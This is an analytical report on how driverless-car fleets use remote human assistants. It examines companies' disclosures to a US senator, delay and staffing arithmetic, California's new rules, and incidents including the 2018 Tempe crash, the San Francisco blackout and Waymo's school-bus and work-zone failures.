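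Students in a flight task are not trained remote staff, and the size of the effect may be quite different for a car. The direction matters, however, because a biased reply weakens the whole case for asking. In the earlier calculation, an unprompted "parked" from someone who errs 2% of the time reduced even odds that the bus was loading to a 2% chance. Now suppose the car asks, "Bus is parked. Pass?" and 10% of people agree without checking. If the bus is loading, the chance of a wrong "yes" is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. If it is parked, the chance of a "yes" is 0.982. The probability that the bus is loading after a "yes" is therefore

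0.118 / (0.118 + 0.982) ≈ 0.107

If one person in ten accepts the car's prompt without looking, the answer is about five times less reassuring. Greater care by the others can't make up for this, because even if they never err, the probability that an accepted prompt is wrong is still about 9%.

Neutral wording is the easiest precaution. "Is the bus loading or parked?" doesn't reveal the car's guess, and "Can you see the whole door?" lets the assistant say that the view is blocked. The software can show its estimate after the person replies and prompt a second look if the two answers differ. This takes a few seconds longer, which is usually acceptable when the car is stationary.

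If time is short, the car can propose the cautious plan, because someone who approves "Wait behind the bus" without looking causes a delay at worst. Fleet operators could also mix recorded scenes with known answers into the real requests, include a wrong suggestion in some of them, and count how often staff accept it. That would measure the bias in the staff who do this work and give them errors to catch during quiet shifts.

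### What driving simulators can establish

Simulators let researchers stage the same near-collision for every participant without hurting anyone, which makes them useful for comparing conditions. If people in a simulator respond 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound than to a light alone, they will probably also respond sooner to the sound in a real car, even if both response times change.

Absolute takeover times are less certain. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality on takeover time, but only 5 of the 129 studies they analyzed used a real car, so the comparison was mostly between simulators. Liang and colleagues found that times from real cars can differ substantially from simulator times. They also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. This is less than half the average from the experiments, but the drivers and circumstances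 differed too much to attribute the gap to the simulators.

Participants in a simulator also know that something is going to happen. A second takeover was a full second faster than the first, so one rehearsal is enough to change the result. Most experiments last an hour or two, and no simulator study reproduces a trip that follows hundreds of uneventful ones, when a safety driver's attention is likely to be worst. Recordings from ordinary roads capture that kind of driving, but the drivers in them choose when to intervene. In Wang and Zhou's collection, drivers started to act before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, so these events are weak evidence of how people respond to a request.

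Small samples are another limit in every setting. If none of 26 drivers missed a deadline, the true share who would miss it could still be as high as about 11%. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would miss it takes about 3,000 drivers with no late responses, which is more than half the number of participants in all 129 studies combined.

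## What companies and regulators disclose about remote assistance

Trained staff answer real queries from driverless vehicles every day, and the companies log the results, which gives them evidence that simulators cannot produce. On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked for some of this evidence. He sent 14 questions about remote assistance to six companies that run or test automated passenger vehicles (Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro) and to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. All seven had replied by 26 March. They described in some detail how they organise the work, but gave few numbers that would show how well remote assistance works.

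### Seven accounts of the same job

Every company says that its automated driving system keeps driving while a person advises it, although Tesla allows an exception. Aurora rules out remote driving most firmly. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that staff cannot drive a truck remotely, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only "if and when it can find a way to do so safely". The table compares the seven companies' letters.

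| Company | What starts a session | What staff may do | Can the system reject the input? | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The car asks | Answer questions, suggest paths | Yes | The car drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
| Tesla | The car or a passenger asks | Advise, change the path, nudge the car; drive it as a last resort | Not stated for advice; the system must grant direct control | Not stated |
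| Zoox | The car asks | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Yes | The car can pull over by itself |
| Aurora | The truck asks | Give information or advice | Yes | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional | The car stops or slows, then asks | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, tell the car to move or stop | Yes | The car finds or keeps a safe position and stops |
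| May Mobility | Unclear | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | Yes; it may also adjust or delay them | Not stated |
| Nuro | The car meets uncertainty or an unusual situation | Give "limited, structured input" | Yes, if the input could create a risk | The car comes to a safe state |

"Not stated" means only that the company left the point out of its letter. May Mobility is unclear about who starts a session. Its staff approve choices that the vehicle proposes, which implies that the vehicle requests the session, but the company also mentions the rate at which its staff start sessions.

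Tesla's exception counts as remote driving under SAE's definition. Staff first try smaller steps, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, a new destination or a reboot. If nothing else works, the car is moving at no more than 2 mph and its system grants access, they may take direct control and drive it at up to 10 mph. In its letter, Tesla describes this as a rare way to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The speed cap limits the harm from network delay, since a car at 10 mph travels only 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

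Waymo has a limited tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of 17 February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Six companies say their systems can reject a remote assistant's input. Tesla, the seventh, lists conditions that must hold before a car accepts a command, such as a good connection, but does not explain what the car does with bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says all seven companies claim their systems can reject input, but questions that claim because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

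That doubt is well founded when the person is answering a factual question. Motional's example of a rejected suggestion is a path with an object in it, and Waymo's is a path that a cyclist is about to enter. In both examples, the car's sensors detect what the person missed. But when the car asks whether a bus is loading, its sensors may detect nothing that contradicts a wrong answer. Zoox promises that its cars will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a car can check guidance only against what it has detected.

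### Staffing and delay

Waymo gives the fullest figures, in its letter and in *Advice, not control* (2026), both dated 17 February. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. The fleet provides over 400,000 paid trips and drives over 4 million miles a week. Roughly half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. Only the US-based agents handle collisions, dealings with the police and other complex events.

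That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but no agent looks after a fixed group of cars. Each agent handles a request and then returns to a common pool, which greatly shortens waits. In the earlier example, 40 cars shared one assistant, each sent a one-minute request about once an hour, and the average wait was two minutes. If 3,000 cars sent requests at the same rate to 70 interchangeable agents, the standard formula gives an average wait of well under a second. Waymo's real waits will be longer because its agents are not fully interchangeable. The system matches each request to an agent with the right certification.

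Pooling stops helping once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, which Waymo says happened during the San Francisco power cut. If those 3,000 cars asked for help twice as often, 100 requests would arrive each minute and the agents could answer 70. The backlog would grow by 30 requests a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than four minutes.

The totals also give an upper limit on the average time agents spend helping with each trip. Seventy agents on duty round the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds per paid trip, including the time they spend waiting for work. This limit is not enough to estimate how often cars ask for help, which also depends on how busy agents are and how long requests take. Cars would be sending two or three requests per trip if agents were busy half the time and a request took 20 seconds, but only about one for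 every three trips if agents were busy a fifth of the time and a request took a minute.

Markey also asked about delay. The figures below are one-way delays, taken from the letters and from his office's later correspondence with the companies. A dash means the office published no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | – |
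| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats the longer delay from the Philippines as a risk of overseas staffing. Waymo argues that network routing matters more than distance, noting that its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Network delay is a small part of the total response time, which Waymo says averages "a matter of seconds". Using the Philippines adds 0.2 seconds for the round trip, which would be 4% of a five-second response. Markey's office cites Neumeier and colleagues' result for remote driving, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

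The more useful number is how long the slowest answers take. Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time until a person starts work on a request. Waymo gave only a rough average, and the other companies gave neither figure. A median doesn't help either, because half of all messages take longer.

May Mobility's remote assistance staff work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts. Neither company gave evidence on whether answers get worse as a shift goes on.

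Half of Waymo's agents hold Philippine rather than American driving licences, although Waymo trains them on American road rules. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk. The concern is reasonable, since an American licence test covers local rules that a foreign one may not, but nobody has published a study comparing how accurately the two groups answer. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus worked in Michigan, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

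### What the figures leave out

All seven companies declined to say how often their vehicles get help from staff. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information. May Mobility added that companies have no standard way to measure it, so comparisons could mislead. That is a fair objection to comparing companies, but a regulator could address it by defining a standard measure.

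Waymo's other stated reason is that the number of requests is not material to judging its system, because the car resolves the vast majority of them by itself before an agent answers. This suggests that Waymo's cars ask early, when most doubts are about to clear up anyway. The rule for asking would favour such a policy, since a car that keeps driving while it waits loses almost no time by asking. A raw count of requests would then exaggerate how much the fleet depends on people. But Waymo does not say how often the cars' own answers were correct, and a car that wrongly decides a loading bus is parked would also count as having resolved its request.

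Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by the time of its letter of 3 March 2026. The company attributes the fall to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These figures are shares, so they do not measure how often cars ask for help. For example, if Motional's cars sent 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, about 90 would have concerned static obstacles. The share could then have fallen to 6% because obstacle requests dropped to about 0.6 while the other ten stayed constant, which would have cut total requests by 89%. It could also have fallen to 6% with obstacle requests still at 90, if other requests rose from ten to 1,410.

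Motional's explanation makes the first case much more likely. But the company does not say what the remaining 94% of requests are about. They may include more scenes that depend on what other road users intend, which are harder for the interaction model to predict and for a person to judge from a screen.

None of the companies published how often staff answer wrongly, which is needed to estimate *h* in the rule for asking, though several probably have the data. Waymo scores agents on correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification after a mistake. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests. May Mobility keeps a database of interactions and turns badly handled ones into training simulations. These records could provide the estimate missing from laboratory studies if reviewers checked each answer against what happened next in the scene as well as against the company's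 procedures.

The error rate matters beyond a single trip because Motional says that paths its staff have reviewed can become "high-confidence training data" for the whole fleet. Without an error rate, outsiders cannot tell whether that confidence is justified.

Markey also asked the companies to list any crashes or near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional says it has had none. Aurora repeated that its staff do not operate the trucks, Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, and Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential. Even a complete list would leave out most wrong answers from remote staff, because a car can be wrongly told to pass a school bus while children are boarding and still not hit anyone.

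Missed requests are the hardest to count because a car that is wrongly confident sends no request to review. To find them, a company would have to search ordinary drives for mistakes, such as illegally passing a school bus, and check whether the car had requested help beforehand. No company disclosed such a count.

### What sets off a request

None of the seven companies says in its letter that epistemic uncertainty triggers its requests. Nuro refers to "uncertainty or unusual situations" and Motional to an "ambiguous or novel situation". Either phrase could equally describe a high epistemic score or a fixed list of difficult scenes. Waymo's cars may ask in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed, so low confidence cannot be their only trigger. May Mobility's staff approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, which sounds more like a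 rule than a measure of uncertainty.

Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023) came closest to describing what triggers remote assistance. When a car was unsure how to proceed, it stopped, and staff began helping if it did not start again. A sensor might be blocked, or the only way forward might cross a lane divider, which the software did not allow. Most often, the car had generated several options and could not choose between them.

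Only the last of these causes resembles the uncertainty that researchers measure, and even that is doubtful, because two plans can score equally well when the model has no uncertainty about the scene. The car at the lane divider may also have had no uncertainty about the scene and needed only permission. In each case, staff responded because the car was not making progress, and the same trigger would apply to the overcautious car waiting behind a parked bus.

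It is therefore unconfirmed whether deployed cars decide when to ask for help using the methods studied in research on epistemic uncertainty. The companies' silence is only weak evidence that the cars don't, because Markey did not ask what signal starts a session and companies have commercial reasons to keep such details secret. But the growth of driverless fleets does not show that thresholds on epistemic uncertainty work in traffic, because those fleets may not use them.

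### Advice or driving?

The companies' argument depends on who controls the vehicle. Waymo's agents answer a specific question, usually within seconds, and the system decides what to do with the answer. They do not watch any car continuously, and Waymo does not rely on them to avoid collisions. The certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo's letter, confirmed that it follows an industry code on remote assistance. Aurora says it led the industry consortium's effort to define the role. The audit is therefore evidence that Waymo meets the industry's definition of assistance, but it does not show whether that definition is right.

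Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is completing part of the driving task, and is therefore a driver. He makes this argument in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, written in early February 2026 after a Senate hearing, while accepting that Waymo's staff do not steer or brake. Waymo had told the Senate that such information is just one additional input. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades. He suggests that a Waymo car might count as a Level 2 system, which needs a human driver, for the few tens of seconds when it is getting help.

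Koopman also asked whether Waymo had ever denied in writing that its assistants are drivers. In its letter to Markey less than two weeks later, Waymo stated that it does not use remote drivers. This answers Koopman's question but doesn't address the argument, because the statement relies on the disputed definition of a driver.

California's rules partly support both sides. The state DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, and that task includes recognising and classifying objects and events. Someone who classifies a school bus for the car could fit that definition. But the same article treats giving information or advice as assistance, as J3016 does in its example of the empty bag. The companies have the better case on terminology. Level 2 is also a poor fit because it requires a driver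 who supervises throughout and can step in at once, and Waymo's agents do neither.

Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify. Having an agent make a car creep forward at a fixed steering angle is similar to parking by key fob, which J3016 counts as remote driving. The classification depends on whether the car's own system still detects obstacles and can block the movement, which Waymo does not explain.

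Koopman's argument about responsibility is stronger. If a car cannot check an answer about a school bus, the remote assistant who gives it has in effect decided whether the car passes, whatever their job title. He also points out that calling the car responsible for its own driving does not help, because a car is not a legal person. Koopman thinks the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That is a better test than the job title, but applying it requires error rates that the companies have not published.

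### Federal requests and California's rules

On 31 March 2026, Markey's office published its findings, and Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate the companies' remote assistance. He accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but argued that they can introduce new risks without proper oversight. School Bus Fleet reported that he was also working on legislation. Markey's office later asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated the five-second window that Tesla uses in its published driver-assistance safety statistics to count crashes after the system disengages. Federal crash reporting uses a 30-second window.

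California began working on its own rules in August 2024. It adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the requirements for remote staff from test fleets to commercial ones.

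An early draft of California's rules would have required a dedicated permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the final version requires one only for remote drivers, while assistants need a valid driving licence. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) records the department's confirmation that a foreign licence counts, so the rules do not bar Waymo's staff in the Philippines for holding foreign licences.

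In California, remote assistants must be trained and certified for their tasks. They must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions. Stopping a car is an override, so assistants must be able to do more than advise it.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever their vehicles are on public roads. Someone who knows the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The same time limit applies to a voice link at the vehicle. When officials order vehicles out of an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

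Police can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. According to the Assembly's briefing, the notice carries no specified penalty, and the power took effect on 1 January 2026. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) instead gives 1 July, which fits better with rules adopted in April.

The rules will give the department some of the information that Markey could not get. A company applying for a driverless permit must submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. The safety case must summarise the conditions that trigger remote assistance, the criteria for starting it and the response times. It must also give average and maximum delays, and describe how the company tested that its operations can cope with them. A company that uses epistemic uncertainty as a trigger would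 presumably have to say so, although the rules require only a "broad summary".

Regular reports reveal less. California no longer requires companies to report disengagements, but it now requires them to report immobilisations, meaning stops in an active traffic lane from which a driverless car cannot continue. For each one, the company must report how long the car was stopped, what the company tried before someone moved the car manually, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. If a car blocks a lane for ten minutes and then follows a path suggested by a remote assistant, the company does not have to report the stop as an immobilisation.

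## Incidents in which the car asked, did not ask, or was answered wrongly

Companies don't publish how often remote staff give wrong answers, but a few failures on public roads are documented in detail. In one case investigators read the car's logs, and in others a regulator demanded an explanation or someone nearby was filming. These cases include conditions missing from the simulations, such as a safety driver looking at a phone and hundreds of cars needing help at once.

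### Tempe, 2018: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

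The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
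| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane and stationary, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a newly detected object and predicted that she would stay still or move along the adjacent lane.

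The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By the end of the delay, it was too late to avoid the collision. The car sounded an alert and began to slow down 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver took the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

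The safety driver had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

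The unstable label could have triggered a much earlier alert. Suppose the car had alerted the driver when the label first changed, 5.2 seconds before impact, and she had responded in 2.72 seconds, the average in the studies Zhang and colleagues collected. The car would still have been about 50 metres from the point of impact, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. An alert 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label first changed to "bicycle", would have been too late for a driver with an average response time.

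These figures don't show that a rule based on changing labels would work. Labels may change often for harmless objects too, and the NTSB did not count how many false alarms such a rule would cause. A driver absorbed in her phone might also have taken longer than average to respond. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

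By the time the software recognised the danger, the car needed to brake without waiting for a person. Full braking from that moment would not have prevented the impact, but by the same calculation it would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many questions at once

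On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Some of them also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited at the intersection until someone answered.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems in the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

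Over those 11 hours, Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. The commission defines such a stop as one from which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that only a review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. It also attributes some of the stops to congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle ahead, rather than to dark signals. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved.

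The stops add up to at least 53 hours. The exact total is unknown because Waymo did not answer when the commission asked how long the stops had lasted. Waymo also did not disclose how many requests the cars had sent or how many agents were on duty. In a blog post quoted by Smith, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings therefore probably went well, but dividing the number of stops by the number of crossings would not give a failure rate, because some stops had nothing to do with signals and one car may have stopped several times at the same intersection.

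#### Why shared novelty overloads staff

A shared pool of agents keeps waits short only when cars ask at different times and for unrelated reasons. In a power cut, much of the fleet encounters the same unfamiliar situation at once, and each car encounters it again at the next intersection.

This can quickly overload a pool of agents. Waymo's figures from February 2026 round to 70 agents and 3,000 cars. If a question takes 30 seconds to answer, the agents can answer 140 questions a minute. If each car asks once an hour, 50 questions arrive each minute, and the agents are busy only about a third of the time.

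Now suppose that 800 of the cars are in a blackout, and each asks again three minutes after its last answer. The other 2,200 still ask once an hour, which takes up 36.7 answers a minute. If agents serve those cars first, they have 103.3 answers a minute left for the 800. Let W be the time in minutes from asking to getting an answer. Each of the 800 cars gets one answer every 3 + W minutes, so

800 / (3 + W) = 103.3

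which gives W ≈ 4.7 minutes. Each car would drive for three minutes and then wait for 4.7, so about 490 of the 800 would be waiting at any moment. Only about a quarter of the fleet has changed its behaviour, but answering everyone without a queue would take about 133 agents.

The order in which agents take the requests matters too. If they handled all requests in order of arrival, every car in the fleet would wait about 4.6 minutes, including those in places with working traffic lights. Serving the 2,200 first would spare them nearly all of this wait and add only about 11 seconds per answer for the 800. Smith suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the shortage of staff alone would. He also noticed in pictures of the scene that some cars were blocking others. A car stuck behind another can't act on an answer until the one in front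 moves.

Long queues also change whether a car should ask. The earlier rule for asking set a penalty of 10 for the delay and 1,000 for an error. If 10 is the penalty for a 30-second delay and the penalty grows in proportion to the wait, a 4.7-minute delay has a penalty of about 95. Asking would then be justified only if the answer reduced the chance of error by at least 9.5 percentage points, which is impossible if that chance is only 5%. In that case, a car that recognises a dark signal and can treat it as a four-way stop should go ahead without asking. To apply such a rule, the car would need data on the queue's length.

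Waymo's fixes address the cause of the queue. The company now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. In the illustrative calculation, the constant backlog disappears if each of the 800 cars waits at least seven and a quarter minutes after an answer before sending another request.

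Marking a region lets one person's knowledge replace hundreds of separate answers, but a mistake spreads just as widely, as it does with retraining. If staff marked too large an area or removed the mark too late, cars might not ask about signals that were dark for some other reason. Waymo has not published any results from using the system in a later power cut.

Smith also argues that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, might be better classified as Level 3 than Level 4. He wants SAE's standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. California's new reporting rule for immobilisations would not cover most of that evening's stops.

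### Austin, January 2026: a wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin, the car stopped and asked about the right thing, but the person gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident using video evidence. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight and clear.

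An empty Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

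The car's first response was safe because it stopped before asking, so it had no deadline for an answer. The NTSB does not explain why the agent answered "No". The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could apply to either. The agent may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading, which would be the same mistake the model trained on delivery vans made. Investigators could test these possible explanations by examining the images the agent saw, how long the agent looked, and how agents answer similar questions.

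It is also unclear how the car's software used the answer. Waymo says that its system treats answers as advice, but here the car followed a wrong answer even though the evidence against it was clearly visible. The software may have treated the answer as decisive, or it may already have estimated that the signals were unlikely to be active. If the outcomes are weighted as in the earlier bus calculation and the agent errs 2% of the time, a car that weighed the answer correctly would have passed only if it had put the chance of active signals below about one in three before receiving the answer. The logs should contain that estimate, if the software computed one.

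Waymo had already recalled its software over how its cars behaved around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes an incident on 22 September 2025 in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo notified the regulator of the recall in December, and it covered 3,067 vehicles. The January incident happened after Waymo said it had updated the affected cars.

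The NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the software update had solved the problem. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete.

The share of these incidents that involved a remote agent's answer is not public, but the remedy depends on it. If most followed a wrong answer, Waymo would need to change its questions, its training or how its software weighs replies. If most of the cars drove on without asking, the problem would lie mainly in the driving software. The NTSB is still investigating the January incident and similar ones in Austin, and has not determined a probable cause.

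### An ambulance in Austin

Sometimes a bystander or a police officer corrects the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that the Waymo car that blocked an ambulance near the Austin shooting had stopped sideways while attempting a U-turn. In the article's timeline, based on a bystander's video, a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He took about 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat, and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving system and move the car into a parking garage.

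Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police reported no serious consequences. Axios does not report whether the car had asked for help before the officer arrived, or whether a remote agent had tried to move it. A person who steers the car away can correct its action without knowing what the software got wrong.

### Freeway work zones, April to November 2026

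Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway work zones in 2026, and public records contain little information about whether the cars asked for help. The main source on the first 13 incidents is Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone |
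| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered a construction closure |
| 6 November | I-280, San Francisco | 1 | Tried to pass police cars holding back traffic |

#### What went wrong in the first 13 incidents

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the ramp closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. These work zones were planned, so a person could have entered the closures in the fleet's maps before any car arrived, and no car would have had to ask a person for help.

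In the Bay Area incidents, by contrast, the cars crossed a line of cones from an adjacent lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It does not say which explanation applies to which of the seven cars, and it left the recall form's separate field for the cause blank.

The two explanations have different implications for asking. A car that doesn't recognise a work zone may have no reason to ask about it. If the car recognises the zone but rates a merging truck as more dangerous than the cones, it may have low uncertainty about the scene and still choose badly. An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty could fail to go off in both cases.

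#### Did the car in May ask for help?

One passenger's account suggests that a remote worker was involved in May. Elliot Slade posted videos of a night-time ride in which his car drove through cones into a work zone and accelerated while police pursued it. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, he says that the car first tried to merge into other lanes. It eventually left the work zone and took an exit. The date and place suggest that this was one of the seven incidents on 18 May.

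The news site SFist (2026) reported that a second video showed a remote operator taking over the car before it entered the work zone. Slade was less definite, writing that "a remote operator or something came on board" and told the passengers to keep their seatbelts on (quoted by the motoring site Guessing Headlights, 2026). The car then tried to merge and, when it couldn't, drove through the cones.

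Slade may have heard a recorded message or a member of Waymo's Rider Support team, rather than someone guiding the car. According to Waymo's filing on the San Francisco power cut, this team contacts passengers when the car's software detects an interruption to the trip, and Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened if a car cannot proceed. In any of these cases, the car had probably detected a problem before it drove through the cones, but that doesn't establish that it sent a query about the work zone, that an agent answered, or that an agent told it to go through.

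The car may have asked and received bad advice, asked and acted before an answer came, or never asked about the cones. Waymo has not published the logs, which could show which of these happened. The remedy in the recall report includes enabling "more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway work zone. This suggests that staff could not previously do enough to help a car there, but it does not show whether the cars had asked.

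#### The recall and the return to freeways

Waymo suspended freeway rides in May. On 8 June, it decided to recall all 3,871 of its vehicles that had the fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a driver. It began updating their software on 16 June and resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, dates the return to freeways in California and Arizona to late July and early August. The 25 June date may refer to driving without paying passengers, though the recall report does not specify this.

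The update was meant to make the cars recognise work zones more reliably, give the zones more priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Slowing down also gives a person more time to respond. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), there were no reports of injuries or deaths linked to the defect.

#### November and California's ban

The problem recurred within about three months after passenger rides resumed. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo car encountered a traffic break on I-280, in which highway patrol officers held traffic behind their cars while someone cleared debris.

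In a traffic break, familiar objects behave in an unfamiliar way. The interaction model has to infer that patrol cars weaving slowly or standing across the lanes are signalling that all traffic must stay behind them. A model that treated them as slow vehicles would look for a gap. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening and hesitated, and an officer then swerved into the gap. The car stopped trying to pass and stayed in the line of stopped traffic. Barmann describes the car as more aggressive, saying it tried to blast past the patrol cars.

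The highway patrol told reporters that it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident. That rules out coordination between the officers and Waymo's staff, but the car could still have sent a query to a remote agent. It might have hesitated because it was waiting for an answer, or only because its planner kept switching between two paths. The officers corrected the car without communicating with its software, by blocking the gap so that stopping became the obvious choice.

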